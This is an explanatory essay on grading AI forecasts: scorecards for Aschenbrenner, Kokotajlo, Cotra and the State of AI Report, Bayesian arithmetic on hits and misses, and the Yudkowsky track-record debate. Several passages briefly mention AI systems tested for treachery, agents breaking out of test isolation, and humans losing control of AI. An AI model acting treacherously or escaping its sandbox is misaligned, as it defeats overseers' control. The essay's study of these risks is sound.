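Two graders can easily disagree about which prediction missed most clearly. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027. In *How did Leopold do* (2026), Jamie Harris chose revenue as the essay's clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. Readers objected that the prediction was off by less than a factor of two and that it wasn't yet April, and Harris softened the wording. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard*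 (2026) instead chose the prediction that open-source models would fade. It also stated in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes later changes to the verdicts easier to judge.

### Essays that people remember because they came true

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) interviews him about it and calls the predictions "frighteningly accurate". He foresaw that developers would make models think for longer instead of only making them bigger, and that AI assistants would arrive in 2026. He also predicted that safety researchers would set up situations where an AI could benefit from treachery, and then argue about the confusing results. Collier says this happened a lot in 2025.

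The essay also had clear misses. Kokotajlo expected far more AI propaganda, a quicker end to the chip shortage, and agents that learned from games such as Diplomacy. He said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years, and that his predictions about chip factories weren't numerical enough to judge properly.

Two people graded Kokotajlo's 2021 essay without a grading rule, and one of them was Kokotajlo. He was frank about his mistakes, but the choice of essay is a bigger problem than bias in the interview, because people still read this one because it aged well. If 50 people had written such scenarios in 2021, and each had a 5% chance of looking prescient by luck, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them did. *AI 2027* is a better test of Kokotajlo's skill because people were watching it from the day it came out.

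After the Hugging Face break-in, Luke Muehlhauser chose four texts from before 2015 and asked Claude how prescient their warnings had been. The texts included a paper that Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. According to Muehlhauser's summary, Claude found that both got the shape of the problem mostly right but the shape of the technology mostly wrong.

The assessments deserve little weight as grades. Muehlhauser says he hasn't vetted them. He asked Claude for an overall impression and the clearest errors, without setting criteria for each claim, and Claude already had information about what had happened. Both he and Amodei, who now runs the company that makes Claude, took part in the 2013 conversation, one of the four texts. The assessments could still help a human grader find passages worth checking.

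### Records kept from the start

The annual State of AI Report (2026) ends with about ten predictions for the following year, and the next edition grades them. From 2018 to 2025 it made 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Its success rate was 48%, or 57% if partial hits count as half. Publishing every miss makes this record much more trustworthy than a list of successes. But the predictions have no probabilities, so it is hard to say whether 48% is a good result.

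Cotra's forecasts for 2025 have fewer of these problems. She registered them in December 2024 in a survey run by the organisation Sage, which later determined the answers. According to her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she was too optimistic about almost every benchmark and far too low on AI companies' revenue. She predicted revenue of about $17 billion and the answer was $30.5 billion, a miss that a grader can't excuse by appealing to the spirit of the prediction.

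For 2026 Cotra also listed ten tasks. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. In August she graded them early with the help of two AI models (Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026)). The models gave different answers on whether an AI could already organise a child's birthday party. One of the 20% tasks was to write a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal. AI agents had solved over a dozen open problems, but several people doubted that they could explain the work well enough, and Cotra judged the prediction "beaten in spirit". Her Brier score on that question is 0.64 if the task counts as done and 0.04 if it doesn't. The choice changes her ten-question average by 0.06, which is large compared with the 0.16 average that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect.

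### How many hits are enough?

Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 20% chance, while the crowd gives each a 5% chance. The table shows how likely each result is if the forecaster is right and if the crowd is right.

| Events that happen | Chance if 20% is right | Chance if 5% is right | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 60% | The crowd, by 5.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 27% | 32% | The crowd, by 1.2 to 1 |
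| 2 | 30% | 7% | The forecaster, by 4 to 1 |
| 3 | 20% | 1% | The forecaster, by 19 to 1 |

The chance of two or more hits is 0.62 if the forecaster is right and 0.09 if the crowd is. A forecaster with exactly two hits has done well, even though eight of the ten warnings didn't come true. But a reader who initially gave the forecaster a 10% chance of being right should only raise that to about 31%.

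Selective quotation can greatly exaggerate the evidence. The forecaster gave each warning a 20% chance of coming true and the crowd gave it 5%, so each hit favours the forecaster by 4 to 1. Someone who hears only about the two hits will think the evidence favours the forecaster by 16 to 1. Each miss favours the crowd slightly (95% against 80%), and the eight misses bring the total down to about 4 to 1. If the forecaster had made 40 such warnings and quoted only the two that came true, the full record would favour the crowd by about 43 to 1.

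Choosing whose record to judge after the outcomes are known has a similar effect. If 100 people each give ten such warnings and the crowd's probability is correct for every warning, about nine of them will still have two or more hits.

These figures assume that the events are independent, but one incident can fulfil several warnings at once. Suppose the ten events form five pairs, and both events in a pair always happen together. Two hits then amount to a single success and favour the forecaster by only 2 to 1. The chance of getting at least two hits by luck rises from 9% to 23%. A grader should therefore group warnings that share a cause or a source, and count each group roughly once.

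On average, the evidence reaches 20 to 1 in favour of a forecaster who is right about the 20% after about 21 independent events, and 20 to 1 against one who is wrong after about 32. Few people have made that many separate warnings about AI behaviour. For very rare events, the record will never be long enough. Cotra gave a 0.5% chance that humans would permanently lose control of some AI systems by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, the result will favour her over someone who said 5% by only 1.05 to 1.

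### Why a good warner is often wrong

Most warnings of 20% will be false alarms even if the forecaster is right, but they can still be worth acting on. If a precaution costs C and avoids a loss of L, a developer should take it whenever the probability of the event is higher than

C / L

Suppose stronger isolation for one test of an agent costs $50,000 and would prevent a break-in costing $1 million. The threshold for buying it is then a 5% chance of a break-in. A forecaster gives each of 20 tests a 20% chance of a break-in, and those probabilities are accurate. The developer spends $1 million on isolating all 20 and gains $3 million on average, because four of the tests would have had a break-in and the other 16 would have been safe anyway.

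If the true chance is 4%, the same precautions prevent 0.8 break-ins on average and the developer loses $200,000. The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works. If stronger isolation stops half of break-ins, it avoids $500,000 in losses per attempted break-in on average, and the threshold rises to 10%.

This calculation leaves out the risk that staff who hear too many false alarms will stop responding. Even if the forecaster's 20% estimate is right, there is a one-in-three chance that the first five warnings will all be false alarms, so a developer that stops listening after five will often dismiss a good forecaster. It should check whether about one warning in five comes true. One hit or none in 20 warnings would be a better reason for doubt, since a forecaster whose estimate is right has only a 7% chance of doing so badly. If the developer takes precautions in the meantime,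 it will need to test an unprotected copy in a closed setting to find out whether the warning would have come true.

A large possible loss doesn't justify exaggerating its probability. If the loss would be $1 billion, the same $50,000 precaution is worthwhile when the chance of that loss is above 0.005%, so someone who believes the chance is 0.1% can recommend the precaution without claiming 20%.

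### Can someone claim a record without scores?

In May 2022 the LessWrong user Jotto999 argued that Yudkowsky was taking credit for a forecasting record he didn't have (*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, 2022). Metaculus' forecast date for a "weakly general" AI had just moved years earlier, partly in response to Gato, a DeepMind system that could both chat and play games. Yudkowsky had mocked people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", but he published no forecasts on Metaculus. Jotto999 thought anyone who criticises scored forecasts should publish a probability distribution that others can score.

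Kokotajlo replied that the post was unfair because Yudkowsky had never literally claimed a great record. Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo thought his own forecasts about human-level AI were better than the typical Metaculus forecast, but he wouldn't claim a better record, since he barely had one. He agreed that outsiders could reasonably trust Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky. Someone can have good judgement without a record to prove it, but strangers can then judge that person only by their arguments.

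Yudkowsky answered that he had made a successful prediction. In April he had asked what Metaculus' forecast would look like in three years, which implied that it would shorten again, and it did within a month. Eli Tyre objected that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question, and everyone would probably have forgotten it. Another commenter, artifex, pointed out that the forecast was so volatile that most people on Metaculus would have predicted another five-year drop within three years. Later in 2022 the forecast moved from 2036 to 2043, and then back to 2038. So even if Yudkowsky's question counts as a prediction, he earns little credit for disagreeing with the crowd.

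David Johnston, one of the Metaculus forecasters, moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026 after Gato. He said he had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to build a single system that did everything the question required. He changed his forecast partly because of how the question was worded, so the change isn't good evidence that he had been slow to notice progress in AI.

The commenter adamShimi defended Yudkowsky's refusal to give dates, arguing that someone may know qualitative things about the future without enough information to give an honest number. Jotto999 replied that an uncertain forecaster should give a wider distribution, which is the better position on any question with a clear outcome.

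Others looked for a record in old debates and bets. Zack Davis recalled Hanson's prediction that AI would learn to use CYC, a hand-built database of common sense, well before it could use ordinary human writing. Language models have since done the reverse, which favours Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in a 2008 debate. Christiano agreed that Yudkowsky looked better on some points, but thought Yudkowsky's idea that a small group could take over the world with AI looked worse than ever. Davis warned that judging whose worldview was "less surprised" is too subjective to count as a track record. Other commenters found that Yudkowsky had bought shares on the day the market hit its 2020 low, and that a public list of bets showed him with two losses and no wins, so either fact alone would have been a misleading summary of his record.

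The most useful evidence was a bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8% and Yudkowsky at 16%. He expected the result to be "mostly noise", and they had struggled to agree on even one question. AI models did reach gold in 2025, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast by 2 to 1. He would need five such wins in a row for the evidence to pass 20 to 1.
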